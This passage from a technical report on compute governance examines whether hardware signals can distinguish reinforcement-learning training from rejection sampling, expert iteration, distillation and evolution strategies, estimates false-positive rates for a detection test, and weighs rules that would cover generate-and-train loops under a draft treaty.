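| Best of 32 responses | 0.03 |

A ratio of 0.03 would be hard to reconcile with ordinary GRPO, but a ratio of 1 would not rule out fine-tuning on correct responses. GRPO's ratio also depends on the policy's accuracy if it drops groups whose responses all get the same reward. This idea is behind many of the methods that Gholipour and colleagues survey. The ratio is then 0.99 if the policy is 50 percent accurate on every prompt, and 0.57 if it is 90 percent accurate.

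An outside observer would also have trouble measuring the ratio. In the colocated example, training takes 60 seconds and generation takes 140. With decode at 5 percent of peak speed and training at 40 percent, generating a token takes 40/15 times as long as training on it. The estimated ratio is then (60/140) × (40/15) = 1.14. If decode ran at 10 percent of peak instead, the ratio would be 0.57. An observer who knows the decode speed only to within a factor of two can't tell whether the trainer used all the responses or half of them.

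### Cases near the boundary

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates many responses and trains on the best, is the method most similar to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains that rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning and can come before or after a reinforcement-learning stage. The software doesn't distinguish the two methods either, since *OpenRLHF* (2024), a framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback, also runs rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

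Meta trained *Llama 2* (2023) with rejection sampling alone up to the fourth version of its training on human preferences, and afterwards added PPO on top. Only the largest model, with 70 billion weights, generated responses for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on those responses, so the machines training them did not need to send weights back to the generator.

One round of rejection sampling can produce a drift in response length like the one often seen in a reinforcement-learning loop. *Aryabhata* (2025) describes a model for an Indian engineering entrance examination. Its developers generated four solutions to each question, kept the correct ones and trained first on questions where all four were correct, then on harder ones. Harder questions tend to need longer solutions, so the training text probably lengthened over time, although the dataset was fixed. The developers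 also used reinforcement learning, on the 31,470 questions where none of the four solutions was correct.

Expert iteration repeats the round of generation and fine-tuning a varying number of times. Zelikman and colleagues ran 16 rounds with a 6-billion-parameter model in their arithmetic experiment. By default, the first round had 40 optimizer steps and each later round had 20 percent more, which would make about 616 steps in the sixteenth. An observer would see the training phases grow steadily longer, whereas those of a typical GRPO run are all similarly short.

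*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested a related method, ReST-EM, on mathematics and programming problems. Gains diminished after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting a small set of problems. Like STaR, ReST-EM starts each round of training from the original model, though the newly trained model generates the next set of responses. The trainer must therefore reload the original weights every round. If the network log covers storage, this could show up as a large transfer that GRPO doesn't need.

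These differences shrink as the rounds get smaller. Singh and colleagues note that some versions of expert iteration generate and train on one small batch at a time instead of the whole dataset. A version that also continues from the latest weights alternates between generation and training in the same pattern as GRPO, so no natural gap separates the two methods.

Preference optimization has a similar range. Direct preference optimization normally uses stored responses, but in the online version the newest model generates them, a person or program ranks them, and the trainer updates the model before it generates again. The frozen reference model processes every response, as it does in GRPO with the drift penalty. An observer would have very little evidence to distinguish online direct preference optimization from this form of GRPO.

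On-policy distillation also alternates between generation and training. A small model, the student, generates responses, and a larger teacher model computes the probability of each token in them. The trainer then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher's forward pass looks like scoring by a reward model, and the student must generate new responses after each update. Whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition, because a developer can treat the teacher's probabilities as a reward for each token.

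Fine-tuning with frequent tests looks similar to reinforcement learning on the network because it also alternates between training and generation. It may contain no loop from generation back to training, though, since the test results affect training only if the developer uses them to decide when to stop. Kimpson's recordings of undisguised training included fine-tuning runs with frequent tests.

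The other case is a public service whose operator often refreshes the model. The trainer may use new documents, which doesn't require the service's answers, or it may use answers that customers have rated. With rated answers, the service is the generator, and customers supply both the prompts and the rewards. The traffic into the serving chips would be the same either way, and the amount of text returning to the trainer might be too small to notice.

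### Cases that lack the expected signals

Some reinforcement learning generates no text during the training stage. Havrilla and colleagues also tested return-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains on stored solutions. They labeled each step of a solution as good or bad according to how often the model reached the right answer from there. The model learned to predict the next step given the label, and at test time they asked it for good steps. The training stage is ordinary next-token prediction, so a monitor that missed the earlier sampling would record the run as supervised fine-tuning.

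Developers can also apply a policy gradient to stored responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that negative weights can then make training fail catastrophically. The simple fix is to remove the negative examples, which turns the method into reward-weighted fine-tuning.

Evolution strategies have the opposite gap, since they generate but have no backward pass. The software makes N slightly altered copies of the weights, lets each one answer prompts and scores the answers. It then moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well:

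w ← w + α · (1/N) Σ F_i · ε_i,

where ε_i is the random change in copy i, F_i its score and α the step size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this approach to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a version that gives every response in a generation batch its own altered weights without slowing generation.

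A classifier that detects backward passes would probably label this as inference. Weight transfers can disappear too, because every chip can recreate the random changes from a short seed. The chips exchange only seeds and scores, and each calculates the new weights itself. A synchronized pause after each batch might remain, but offline batch inference can also produce one.

A missing backward pass isn't evidence of reinforcement learning either. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* discusses earlier methods that estimate a gradient from two forward passes and use it for supervised fine-tuning. Those runs don't need decoding, so they would look like a long series of prefill passes.

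The table summarizes the cases, assuming full weight transfers and, except for the served model, chips that alternate between generating and training. The entries for hardware signals are inferred from how each method works.

| Case | Switches from generation to training | New weights for the generator | Training needs new responses | Backward pass | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
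| GRPO or PPO | Often hundreds | Every update | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same loop, correct responses only | Often hundreds | Every update | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| One round of rejection sampling | One | None | Once | Yes | By some definitions |
| Expert iteration | 2 to 16 in the examples | Every round | Yes | Yes | By some definitions |
| Online preference optimization | From two to hundreds | Every round | Yes | Yes | By some definitions |
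| On-policy distillation | Often hundreds | Every update | Yes | Yes | By some definitions |
| Fine-tuning with frequent tests | Many | Before every test | No | Yes | No |
| Served model, often refreshed | None on a given chip | Every refresh | Only if it trains on its own answers | Yes | Depends on the data |
| Reinforcement learning on stored data | None | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | None | Can be none | Yes | No | By some definitions |

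GRPO and on-policy distillation have the same entries in every signal column, and online preference optimization can match them. Reinforcement learning on stored data has the same entries as plain supervised fine-tuning. Therefore, no combination of these signals can classify every case correctly.

### How many flagged jobs would be reinforcement learning

Even a good test would flag many jobs that aren't reinforcement learning if reinforcement learning is uncommon. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs and 50 of them are reinforcement learning. The sequence test has no measured error rates, so this example uses those of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which labeled 98.9 percent of training windows and 3.06 percent of all other windows as training. Applying those rates to whole jobs is an assumption.

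The test would flag 49 of the 50 reinforcement-learning jobs and 29 of the other 950. The share of flagged jobs that really are reinforcement learning is

(0.05 × 0.989) / (0.05 × 0.989 + 0.95 × 0.0306) = 0.63.

That calculation applies the same false-positive rate to all 950 other jobs. Suppose instead that 50 of them are loops of another kind, such as on-policy distillation, and that the test flags them as often as it flags reinforcement learning. It would then flag 49 reinforcement-learning jobs, 49 other loops and 28 of the remaining 900. Reinforcement learning would make up 39 percent of the flagged jobs.

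Better instruments could remove the 28 errors, but that would raise the share only to 50 percent. To raise it further, an inspector would need to look at code or data, or rerun part of the work. The test would still help an inspector decide where to look, because it would cut the jobs to inspect from 1,000 to about 126 and miss only one of the 50.

### Regulating the loop itself

A rule could avoid the problem by not mentioning reinforcement learning. It could cover any procedure in which a model generates text, trains on it and generates again, beyond some number of rounds. This is much closer to what hardware signals might show. The gradient derivation also supports such a rule, because a policy gradient and fine-tuning on the same fresh, correct responses are the same computation, and the rule would treat them alike.

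The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is broader still, because it counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters as training. An inspector wouldn't need to distinguish reinforcement learning from fine-tuning to enforce its compute ceilings, but would need to for larger runs, which may use only approved techniques.

A rule covering loops of generation and training would apply to a lot of ordinary work. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) trains groups of models to learn when they know an answer and when to look it up. It repeatedly generates rollouts, keeps the good ones and trains on them, a method it describes as common in post-training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) has a related aim and uses evolution strategies. The rule would also apply to the examination model in *Aryabhata*, to companies that distill a large model into a cheaper one, and to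 training that makes a model more helpful or less likely to assist with crime. Exempting safety work would require evidence about the tasks, which hardware readings can't provide.

A compute threshold would exempt most academic projects. If responses in the PPO runs by Havrilla and colleagues averaged 300 tokens, each run of the 7-billion-weight model would have taken about 1.4 × 10^19 operations for generation and four training passes. That is roughly 1/700 of the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty starts to require approval and monitoring. The threshold would still cover large commercial runs, whatever their purpose.

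Operators could respond by using fewer, larger rounds, such as nine if the rule began at ten. This might also save some time, as *ReST-RL* (2025) identifies repeated sampling as a main bottleneck of reinforcement learning and notes that sampling everything beforehand is easy to spread across many chips. The expert-iteration results suggest that a few rounds can be enough, while the comparison in *DeepSeekMath* suggests that stale responses eventually limit a model's improvement. Neither tested the largest current models or tasks that take hours, so it is unknown how much staying under such a limit would reduce performance.

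Registration would be milder than a ban. Operators would declare their loops, and the sequence test would only have to find undeclared ones. Expert iteration and distillation would no longer count as false alarms, because they would have to be registered too. Fine-tuning with frequent tests could still cause false alarms, and the sequence test would still miss reinforcement learning on stored data.
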